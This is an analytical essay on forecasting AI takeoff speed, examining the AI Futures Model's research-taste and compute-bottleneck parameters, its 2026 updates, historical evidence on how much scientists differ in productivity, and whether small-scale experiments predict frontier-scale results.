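The arrival date of the automated coder and the length of the takeoff depend on different guesses. The date is very sensitive to how the trend in AI coding ability continues. METR objects that the date can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete is easier than the last.

The length of the takeoff is most sensitive to the taste slope. According to Kwa's summary of the sensitivity analysis, several other parameters can also stretch the time from the automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years:

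- the taste multiplier of the top human researcher
- the taste that an automated coder starts with
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- how far above the best human researcher AI must be to match top experts in every field
- how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, for which the 90% interval runs from 2 to 201

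The slope and the top researcher's multiplier both appear because their product is *m*, as derived above. The growth rate in 2024 plausibly matters through β. Under the growth law, faster past progress from the same growth in inputs implies that the difficulty of finding new ideas was rising more slowly.

The starting taste of an automated coder is another guess. Kokotajlo checked it by finding when AI makes coding about ten times as fast in his default run, which is May 2030. The AI then has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him. He would rather tie taste to the speed-up in coding than to the length of tasks AI can do.

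### The updates of 2026

The forecasters have revised their numbers twice since December. The latest forecast update in a list of AI Futures Project posts running to early October 2026 is from 16 August.

The AI Futures Project's April update was mostly about coding. Faster progress on METR's coding tasks led Lifland to move his median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his by a similar amount. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

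The August update changed the taste parameters themselves. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimates and influenced the first set from Halstead. The AI Futures Project gives these medians:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.3, up from 2.1 | 4, up from 3.7 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Kokotajlo | 3, unchanged | 4, unchanged |

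The update gives the slopes without a unit. If the other December values still hold, the unit can't be standard deviations per tenfold rise in effective compute, because a slope of 2.1 on that scale would produce a taste-only singularity in the median case. The slopes therefore can't safely be compared with Redwood's 1.2.

The ratios between them are still informative. If December's *m* of 0.248 corresponded to a slope of 2.1 and a multiplier of 3.7, Lifland's two changes raise *m* to about 0.29 and lower *b* from 1.21 to about 1.07. Halstead's values would give a *b* of about 0.92 and Kokotajlo's about 0.89. These estimates hold β at 0.315 for all three forecasters. On this rough calculation, Halstead and Kokotajlo now expect a taste-only singularity in the median case, and Lifland is close to the threshold. The forecasters may well use different values of β, which would change these numbers.

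The same update also began simulating the training run that a better algorithm needs before it can improve the AI, which slows takeoff. This delay hardly matters when the speed-up takes a year to double, but it matters a great deal when *b* is below 1, because the doublings soon become shorter than a training run. In Lifland's simulations, the delay works against the effect of his new taste parameters. Kokotajlo kept his old parameters, so the change only makes takeoff slower in his simulations.

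Halstead made two further adjustments to the period between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts. To allow for automated chip production, he gave equal odds to capping each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or leaving it uncapped. He also gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled bottleneck makes every takeoff last at least six months.

The P-Zero result does not fit well with Kokotajlo's check on starting taste. In his default run, AI reached the taste of a median researcher when it made coding about ten times as fast. In August he estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast, yet P-Zero's preliminary results already show Opus 5 matching expert humans. Halstead thinks this suggests that the automated coder may also be nearer than he thought. It could equally mean that taste on tasks with verifiable answers is easier than the taste the AI Futures Model needs,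 in which case Lifland raised his slope based on the wrong skill.

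## Differences between human researchers as the yardstick

Takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model depends on both the taste slope and how much better the best human researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. The AI 2027 forecast also uses this gap for its later milestones. If the best researcher's taste were 2 times the median's rather than 3.7 times, AI would have to move up the human range almost twice as fast to produce the same acceleration.

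Forecasters estimate how much human researchers differ in research taste mostly from two small surveys. Researchers in other fields have measured differences in output among scientists and programmers for a century, but better ideas are only one reason for those differences.

### The two surveys

AI 2027's taste multipliers drew on answers from eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who responded between November 2024 and March 2025. Their median estimates were 6.25 for a company whose staff were all as good as the best, compared with one whose staff were all median, and 3.25 for taste alone. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the first figure.

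The forecasters published only the medians. With eight answers, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth, so 6.25 could come from a 6 and a 6.5 or from a 2.5 and a 10. The respondents were also friends of two people who expect a fast takeoff, and may share their views more than other staff do. And nobody has seen a company made up entirely of copies of its best researcher, so the respondents had to guess.

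Forecasters disagree about whether a company's progress depends on the quality of its average researcher or its best one. The question has the advantage of avoiding this disagreement, because everyone within each of the two companies is equally good, so the average and the best are the same.

A real company has staff of mixed ability, so a forecaster has to estimate where it falls between an all-median company and an all-best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of the 6.25, which places the real company halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The same method applied to taste alone puts today's company at about 1.8 times an all-median one. The AI Futures Model instead averages over the company's researchers and gets 1.09. The survey answers aren't enough to determine which is right.

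The AI Futures Model draws on a later survey of 12 people. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the parameter as the ratio of top to median researchers' value per selected experiment, and says that only some of the model's values are based on empirical data. The December value for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile was 3.70, close to the earlier 3.25. The same forecasters gathered both sets of answers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the surveys were independent.

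The estimate also depends on the choice of the 99.9th percentile, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A respondent who pictures the best researcher in her own group of 100 is thinking of somebody only about 2.3 standard deviations above it. If she answers 3.7, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.75, compared with 1.53 in the model.

### How much scientists and programmers differ

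In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. Under this law, about 60% of authors have a single paper and about 6% have ten or more. Taken literally, it gives the author at the 99.9th percentile about 600 papers against the median author's one. The 600-fold gap reflects more than taste, because many of the people with one paper had left research, and somebody who runs a large laboratory can put her name on a lot of papers.

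In 1957, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, made a fairer comparison of people employed in the same research laboratories. Some published at least 50 times as fast as others, and publication rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution.

Shockley explained the pattern by treating a scientist's output as the product of eight abilities: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with the changes. Someone 50% better at each would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Multiplying many varying factors also tends to produce a lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution.

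On Shockley's list, thinking of the problem, recognising the result and knowing when to stop are matters of taste, and the other five factors are mostly execution and persistence. A 50% advantage in each of the three taste factors multiplies to 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the 26-fold output gap in this example includes a taste gap close to the survey's 3.25. The match is a coincidence, since Shockley chose 50% for illustration, but the example shows how a moderate gap in taste, combined with gaps in the other factors, can produce a large gap in output.

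Studies of programmers control for resources better, because everyone does the same task. The most famous, by Harold Sackman and colleagues in 1968, gave 12 experienced programmers the same problems and found that the slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. But the comparison mixed people using different programming languages and ways of accessing the computer, and later reanalyses put the ratio between 5 and a little over 10. These experiments also measure coding, which the definition of taste leaves out.

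A best-to-worst ratio is also larger than the best-to-median ratio that a takeoff model needs. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the best-to-median ratio is the square root of the best-to-worst ratio, so a best-to-worst ratio of 28 implies a best-to-median ratio of about 5.

The most useful study for separating ability from luck is by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), who followed the careers of physicists and other scientists. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of her papers. To explain this, they modelled the citations a paper collects in ten years as a product:

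$$c = Q\,p$$

*Q* belongs to the scientist and stays constant through her career. *p* is luck, which every scientist draws anew for each paper from the same distribution. In the physics data, the variance of the natural logarithm was about 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of *p* therefore multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, and the same increase for *Q* multiplies them by about 1.6.

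| Evidence | Published gap | Best relative to median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of eight, all skills | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Survey of eight, taste only | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Shockley, publication rates | at least 50, between extremes | about 7 or more |
| Sackman and colleagues, debugging time | 28, between extremes | about 5 |
| The same experiment, reanalysed | 5 to just over 10, between extremes | about 2 to 3 |
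| Sinatra and colleagues, *Q* | variance of 0.21 in the logarithm | about 4, at the 99.9th percentile |

The *Q* figure is surprisingly close to the AI Futures Model's. It is the best outside support for a gap of 3 or 4, but that support is weaker than the close match suggests. *Q* measures how many citations a scientist's papers attract, so it also reflects her reputation, the size of her field and the quality of her collaborators. Her field and her employer's budget could both keep *Q* steady for decades, even if taste had no effect on it.

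The stability of *Q* is relevant to a gap in the AI Futures Model, which leaves out the judgement that researchers gain from experience. If experience were the main difference between scientists, we might expect *Q* to rise over a career. It doesn't, which is mild evidence for a lasting difference between people, although researchers' older experience could also go out of date as the field moves on, cancelling out their gains.

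### From an output gap to a taste gap

Suppose one researcher at an AI company improves its models ten times as much in a year as a colleague does. Before using this tenfold gap in a takeoff model as a measure of research taste, a forecaster has to remove whatever part of it comes from other factors.

Companies give more compute and staff to the researchers they trust. This may be the right decision, but the extra experiments would have helped a less trusted colleague too. Takeoff models already include the number of experiments as throughput, so they count these resources twice if the resources also inflate the taste multiplier.

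The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for similar work, and called this the Matthew effect. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tested it in 2014 by tracking citations to papers that biologists had published before they won a prestigious appointment. Citations rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so the Matthew effect probably explains a small part of the gap in citations between researchers. It might matter more inside an AI company, where many people contribute to a model release and outsiders remember only one of them.

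A researcher who tries a few risky ideas may have one succeed for reasons she couldn't have foreseen. The fewer projects we can observe, the more of the gap between researchers we should attribute to luck.

Companies select for ability, so taste varies less within a company than across the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. A taste gap measured in one population may therefore not hold in the other, though this selection doesn't bias comparisons within a company.

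**Team effects.** Individual output can also understate a researcher's value, because she improves other people's work. Azoulay and colleagues (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. For a scientist with 40 collaborators, that loss equals the output of 2 or 3 researchers, and none of it appears in her own record.

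Suppose the more productive researcher had 4 times the compute and staff. If throughput rises with the square root of resources, as in the simplified calculation above, she ran the equivalent of twice as many experiments, which leaves a fivefold gap per experiment.

Now suppose each researcher led four projects and that luck varies as much relative to ability as it does in the physics data. Averaging over four projects cuts the variance from luck to about 0.23, so ability accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.23), or a little under half, of the variation between people. The best guess for the ability gap is then a little under half of the observed gap on a logarithmic scale:

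$$5^{0.47} \approx 2.1$$

Some of this ability is engineering skill. In the survey of eight, taste accounts for about 64% of the overall gap on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same share here gives a taste gap of about 1.6.

The tenfold gap shrinks to 1.6, and luck accounts for much of the reduction. The same steps give a taste gap of about 2 if each researcher has ten projects, and about 1.2 if each has one. Large experiments at AI companies are expensive, so even a well-known researcher may have only a few big results to judge her by. Team effects would raise the estimate by an amount that depends on how many colleagues take her advice.

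The survey's 3.25 should not necessarily shrink in the same way, because the question asked about a whole company, and a careful respondent would already have set aside differences in compute and luck. But people form their impression of "the best researcher" by seeing who has succeeded, and nobody knows how fully they correct for those differences. If the respondents made no correction, the same two adjustments would reduce 3.25 to about 1.3, a gap so small that better taste would barely matter in a takeoff model. They probably made a partial correction, but the published answers don't show how large it was.

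### Is each standard deviation worth the same?

The AI Futures Model assumes a constant factor per standard deviation. Shockley's argument gives some support for this, since a product of many abilities should be roughly lognormal.

The survey of 12 is roughly consistent with this. According to figures a developer gave in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher was worth a median of 1.01 times as much as one over the whole upper half if the respondents had a company of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times as much if they had 100 in mind.

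For example, if the top researcher of 1,000 has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, she should have about 2.15 times the taste of the researcher at the 90th percentile. The first gap covers 3.1 standard deviations and the second covers 1.8, and both work out to a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation.

The two published ratios are hard to reconcile. The best of 100 people is much closer to the 90th percentile than the best of 1,000 is. If we keep the answers fixed but assume a smaller company, the same gap near the top spans fewer standard deviations, so each one should be worth more. On a logarithmic scale the ratio should rise by about 30%, but the published ratio falls. Perhaps the comment inverts the ratio, or the calculation treated company size differently. Either way, the assumed company size, which nobody checked with the respondents, can change the result by more than the survey's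 reported deviation from 1.

The survey would also struggle to detect a plausible departure from a constant multiplier per standard deviation. Suppose taste is lognormal among all AI researchers and a company hires exactly the top 1%. Its staff are then bunched just above the hiring threshold, with a long tail of exceptional people. Within the company, moving up one standard deviation therefore raises taste by a larger factor near the top than near the middle. If the top researcher in a thousand still has 3.7 times the median's taste, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.65 between the 90th percentile and the top, compared with 1.53 over the whole upper half. The ratio of those multipliers is 1.08, which a survey of 12 people can't distinguish from 1.01.

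Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed signs of such a threshold. Judging by salaries, they thought the gap between the lowest-ranked researcher and the median was much smaller than the gap between the median and the best. They left this out of the AI 2027 forecast for lack of time. The omission matters little once AI is better than the median researcher. It matters more while AI is passing the bottom half of the staff, because AI would pass them more quickly once it reached the threshold.

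### What pay shows

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite pay as evidence that the best researchers are much better than the median. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the most sought-after researchers at frontier companies earn over $30 million a year. That is more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn, and hundreds of times the pay of a postdoc on about $50,000.

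The essay argues that a small difference in quality could produce pay gaps of this size. It relies on the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of superstars, in which small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and a greater quantity of ordinary work can't replace it. AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and all of them benefit from a single improvement to the underlying models. Because compute limits the number of experiments, a company can't make up for mediocre choices of experiments by hiring more people.

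Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring several very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good, but the company can't get the third insight without her.

The value of a researcher's taste also depends on how much compute she directs. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on experiments that one person chooses. If she gets 6% more value from them than the next-best candidate would, she is worth an extra $30 million a year. If the compute budget doubles, so does that extra value. We should therefore expect pay for top researchers to rise as compute budgets grow, even if the gap in taste stays the same.

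Researchers are also paid more for reasons other than choosing better experiments. Epoch AI mentions the race between companies, which makes even a slight advantage seem very valuable, and the trade secrets researchers know from expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run. Many of the best-paid people also manage teams.

In a different labour market, pay can understate differences in ability. Shockley found that laboratory scientists had to raise their output by 30–50% to win a 10% raise. At that rate, a tenfold pay gap at AI companies would imply at least a several-hundredfold gap in output. Epoch AI's example shows that a 1.5-fold gap could be enough. Because the same pay gap is consistent with both figures, a forecaster can't use pay to choose between 2, 3.7 and 6 for the best researcher's taste.

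If several median researchers could do the work of one excellent researcher, a company would hire them and save tens of millions of dollars. Companies instead pay a large premium for excellent researchers, which suggests they don't believe median researchers are a good substitute. This supports modeling taste separately from the number of workers, as the AI Futures Model does, provided the premium is for judgement and not mainly for secrets or prestige.

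## Experiment compute, and where taste enters the formula

AI companies pay a premium for excellent researchers partly because they lack the compute to test every idea. A takeoff would worsen this shortage, because an AI workforce could think up and code experiments far faster than people can but, in a software intelligence explosion, would have to run them on the same chips. Sceptics argue that this would limit progress to a modest multiple of the pace without AI. Whether they are right depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute, and on whether better taste can avoid the shortage altogether.

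### Two versions of the objection

Amdahl's law gives the simple version. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole job becomes faster by:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If coding takes half the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half, coding 100 times as fast makes the project 1.98 times as fast, just under the limit of 2. To get AI 2027's fivefold speed-up from the same coding speed-up alone, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time.

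The law assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments in the same way. A company with nearly free labour would probably change its methods, for example by checking every experiment so thoroughly that few fail. Economists therefore ask how easily one input can replace another. In a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) compares strong complements to left and right shoes, where more of one without the other barely helps, and substitutes to butter and margarine. METR applies this distinction to coding and other research work, and says nobody knows which description fits AI research.

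The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output, however much labour is added.

AI research is vulnerable to this objection because it needs compute. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast. Assuming mathematics needs no compute, he expected it to progress more than 1,000 times as fast.

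### The throughput formula

The AI Futures Model uses the economists' version. In Thomas Kwa's summary of the model, experiment throughput *X* is:

$$X = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour. To account for diminishing returns, the model raises raw compute to the power 0.65 and raw labour to the power 0.5. The weight α determines how much compute matters at the starting point, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The median ρ is −0.155, so the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is 0.87, which makes labour and compute slight complements.

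We can measure both inputs as multiples of their starting levels and give them equal weight. If *L* rises a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, $L^{\rho}$ falls from 1 to 0.343. The average of this and the compute term, which is still 1, is 0.671. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −6.45, gives a throughput of about 13 times its starting level. With unlimited labour, $L^{\rho}$ falls to 0 and throughput reaches $0.5^{-6.45}$, or about 87 times.

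| Rise in *L*, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 87 | 2 |

When ρ is 0, the value used in Forethought's simulation, there is no ceiling. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with *p* at one half, so the simple objection is a special case of the economists' objection. At the AI Futures Model's median ρ, there is a ceiling, but even a millionfold rise in *L* gets only halfway to it.

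These gains are harder to get than the table suggests, because the model adjusts for diminishing returns by taking the square root of labour. A thousandfold rise in *L* therefore requires a millionfold rise in actual coding labour. A thousandfold rise in actual coding labour increases throughput only about 4.5-fold.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to the weight on compute, because its height is $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. The forecasters' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. At the median ρ, these correspond to compute weights of about 0.90 and 0.44. A weight of 0.1 would put the ceiling at nearly three million. A forecaster who is unsure whether labour or compute limits research today is therefore also unsure whether the ceiling matters.

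### Taste as a multiplier

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is *T* × *X*, where *T* is the company's taste and *X* is its experiment throughput. Taste isn't part of the formula for *X*, so a tenfold gain in taste multiplies research effort by ten, however scarce compute is. AI 2027 handled competence in the same way. It first lowered the speed-up to account for scarce compute, then multiplied it by 2.5 for better researchers.

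This choice largely determines how fast takeoff can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that without better experiment selection, research would hit sharply diminishing returns because hardware and experiment speed are limited. Taste is the only input in the model that can keep raising research effort without more compute.

To see how much it matters where taste enters the formula, suppose that AI has already raised *L* a thousandfold, and taste then improves tenfold. The AI Futures Model multiplies research effort by taste. We could instead count the improvement as ten times as much labour, on the grounds that choosing experiments is a kind of thinking, or as ten times as much compute, on the grounds that a well-chosen experiment gets more out of the same chips.

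| How the tenfold gain in taste enters | Gain in research effort, ρ = −0.155 | Gain, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the whole formula | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplies labour, *L* | 1.7 | 1.001 |
| Multiplies compute, *C* | 5.1 | 9.9 |

If taste is counted as labour, its effect is limited. At the median ρ, even infinitely good taste would raise throughput only from 13 to 87, or 6.7-fold. Before applying its ceiling on taste, the model gives a superintelligent AI researcher a taste multiplier of roughly 50, which would increase research effort only 2.2-fold if counted as labour.

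If taste is treated as extra compute, it keeps most of its value, and it keeps more when the compute bottleneck is tighter. Someone who thinks compute severely limits research could therefore still expect large gains from taste. The disagreement is mainly about whether taste saves compute or thinking time.

The placement of taste also affects the chance of a taste-only singularity. With taste outside the formula, progress accelerates only if *m*, the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, exceeds β, which is 0.315. If taste counts as labour, each further gain raises throughput by less. After a thousandfold rise in *L*, a 1% gain in labour raises throughput by only about 0.26%, so progress accelerates only if *m* is above 0.315/0.26, or about 1.2. That is five times the model's median of 0.248. The threshold rises with further gains, so the acceleration would eventually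 stop for any fixed *m*.

### Which placement is right

The case for putting taste outside the formula rests partly on the definition of the taste multiplier, which is how much more progress a researcher gets from each experiment. Doubling the value of each experiment therefore doubles the progress from the same number of experiments.

Greenblatt also argued in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company is about 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. Those employees have plenty of chips, and he was extrapolating far beyond them to reach the 100-fold figure.

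Placing taste outside the formula assumes that a taste multiplier stays the same however little compute there is, and this extrapolation is the weak point. With equal weights and the median ρ, a company with a taste multiplier of 50 could match one with a multiplier of 1 while using about 1/17,000 of the experiment compute. If the second company ran its experiments on 100,000 chips, the first would need about six. Six chips might be enough to test some clever ideas, but not to find out how a very large model behaves.

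There is also a good case for treating part of taste as labour. A thousand ordinary researchers who spend a month debating which experiment to run may choose nearly as well as one brilliant researcher in an afternoon. Whitfill and Wu (2025) take this view in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which lists careful design and selection of experiments among the ways labour can replace compute. Their model therefore includes taste in the formula, as part of labour.

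I think taste in choosing experiments fits most naturally as a multiplier on compute, since a better choice avoids a run that would have taught the company little. Interpreting results is harder to classify, and a single multiplier has to cover both the compute and the time it saves. Noticing that a result is a fluke saves compute if it prevents a larger follow-up experiment, but writing up the analysis faster only saves time.

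### What researchers say about compute

The AI 2027 forecasters ran two informal polls on how much compute affects research speed. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was towards the high end of a range from 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In the other poll, six AI safety researchers expected to work at 0.6 times their current pace with a tenth of their compute, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. Their median estimate for ten times the compute was 1.18 times their current pace.

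The asymmetry in the Slack answers suggests complements. If ρ were 0, cutting compute to a tenth would reverse the effect of having ten times as much, and the pace would fall only to 1/1.18, or 0.85. The respondents expected a much larger drop.

With equal weights, the throughput formula gives 2.0 times the pace for ten times the raw compute and 0.45 times the pace for a tenth of it. The 0.45 is close to the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose for researchers at leading companies. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable illustration, but the polls can't confirm the formula far from today's conditions. Respondents imagined a tenfold change in compute, while a takeoff could change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of many thousands.

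Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the reasoning of the five AI company employees whose answers AI 2027 used. They considered a company with 900 times as much cognitive labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute.

With 900 times the coding labour, the equal-weight formula gives a throughput of about 4.4. The interviewees' average answer implies a software speed-up of about 9. Part of the gap may come from the extra thinking about what to test, which the formula leaves out.

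The five disagreed about how much that thinking would help. One said the gains would be small because many people already choose experiments well. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, and that the AI workforce might pick more of the best ones. The interviewees also described work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. One thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast partly because companies with abundant AI labour could move towards such work. Forethought found its interviewees through existing professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

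### Evidence from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending data covering 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are substitutes.

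They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted research compute in the ordinary way. A 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour could replace compute without limit.

They then counted compute in frontier-scale experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. If both grow tenfold, this count stays the same. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, so they read the result as roughly zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more frontier-scale experiments.

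The same budgets support two opposite answers about whether compute can replace labour. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if it was replacing labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Since companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

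On fixed compute, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the same *r* > 1 threshold as before. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

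Their data are too weak to choose between the two. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments is therefore constant throughout their data, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff.

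Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but the σ from the ordinary count fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated compute prices. A σ of 0.89 makes compute and labour slight complements, and it is very close to the AI Futures Model's 0.87. The agreement is weak support for the model, because the model's σ measures substitution between compute and coding labour alone, while Whitfill and Wu's covers all staff.

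Neither estimate measures the effect of better taste. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so they measure only how well more researchers can replace compute. Their frontier-scale formula includes a factor for how much researchers can learn from experiments smaller than a full training run, but they hold it fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI were better, the factor would rise and the company would in effect have more experiments, as in the compute row of the table above.

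### Davidson's reply

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson answers the compute objection by arguing that economists' estimates of σ come from other fields, and that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research. The main estimate he discusses, from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2014), is for capital and labour in manufacturing plants. A researcher can choose a more informative experiment, shrink it or stop it early, while a factory worker can do little to make a machine turn out more valuable products.

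He concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. The AI Futures Model's median ρ is consistent with this, because it implies a distant ceiling on throughput. At a ρ of −1, compute would become a bottleneck almost immediately, since a tenfold rise in *L* already brings throughput to 91% of its ceiling.

Davidson's argument is strongest against using factory estimates, but it doesn't establish what σ is for AI research. Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure σ directly, and their frontier-scale result supports the opposite conclusion.

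Work from 2026 hasn't settled how much experiment compute would limit an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiment compute as a separate input, and a shortage weakens the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out, so its conditions for an explosion cover only how well AI can replace human thinking. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software alone can't drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is still unclear whether they do.

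## Whether small experiments show what works at frontier scale

The compute an experiment needs depends on how large it must be for researchers to trust the result. If researchers had to test ideas at frontier scale, meaning with about as much compute as it takes to train the largest current models, a company with fixed compute could test only a few ideas a year, however many AI researchers it had. If a test at a thousandth of that scale gave the same result, the company could test thousands.

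Suppose a company can spend the equivalent of ten frontier training runs a year on experiments. It can test ten ideas at full scale or 10,000 at a thousandth of full scale, and it adopts only the best one. If the gains from ideas follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Small tests are far more useful if they rank ideas correctly, and useless if their results are unrelated to gains at frontier scale. The two strategies are equally good if the correlation between small-scale and frontier-scale gains is about 0.4.

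At that correlation, splitting the budget between small and full-scale tests is better than spending it all on either. If the company spends half its budget on 5,000 small tests and the other half on full-scale tests of the best five ideas, it can expect a gain of about 2.4 standard deviations. This is a good reason to test ideas in stages, as Kokotajlo and Lifland describe. It also makes knowing which small results to believe part of research taste.

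### Why a small result might carry over

Researchers track a language model's training by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, in a pattern known as a scaling law:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here *p* is the model's size, measured in adjustable parameters, and *d* is the amount of training data. The constant ε is the loss that remains however large both become. If a developer divides a compute budget *C* between the two in the best way, the law simplifies to $\epsilon + aC^{-\alpha}$. In principle, a researcher can use a new method to train a few small models of different sizes, fit this curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss at frontier scale.

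Researchers have often found these laws unreliable in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the cause is poor tuning. Before each run, researchers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step). Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 or 16 settings at each size, they couldn't reliably fit a scaling law. With 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

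This much tuning is practical because small models take so little compute to train. Developers usually increase data in proportion to parameters, so compute rises with the square of model size. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million or 65,536 models with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small runs could show where to put the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a model stable. The field had needed nearly three years to settle this question. Their small runs, which together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, favoured the design that the field had chosen. But the extrapolation depended on assuming that the designs shared the same ε. If each design had its own, the losing design appeared to win at sizes beyond those they tested. They already knew the right answer,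 so the example doesn't show how well researchers would handle that ambiguity for a new idea.

They advise against simply picking the method with the lowest extrapolated loss. Their fits worked across about one order of magnitude, but small sampling errors grew into large disagreements further out. Their largest model had about 1/2,500 as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion.

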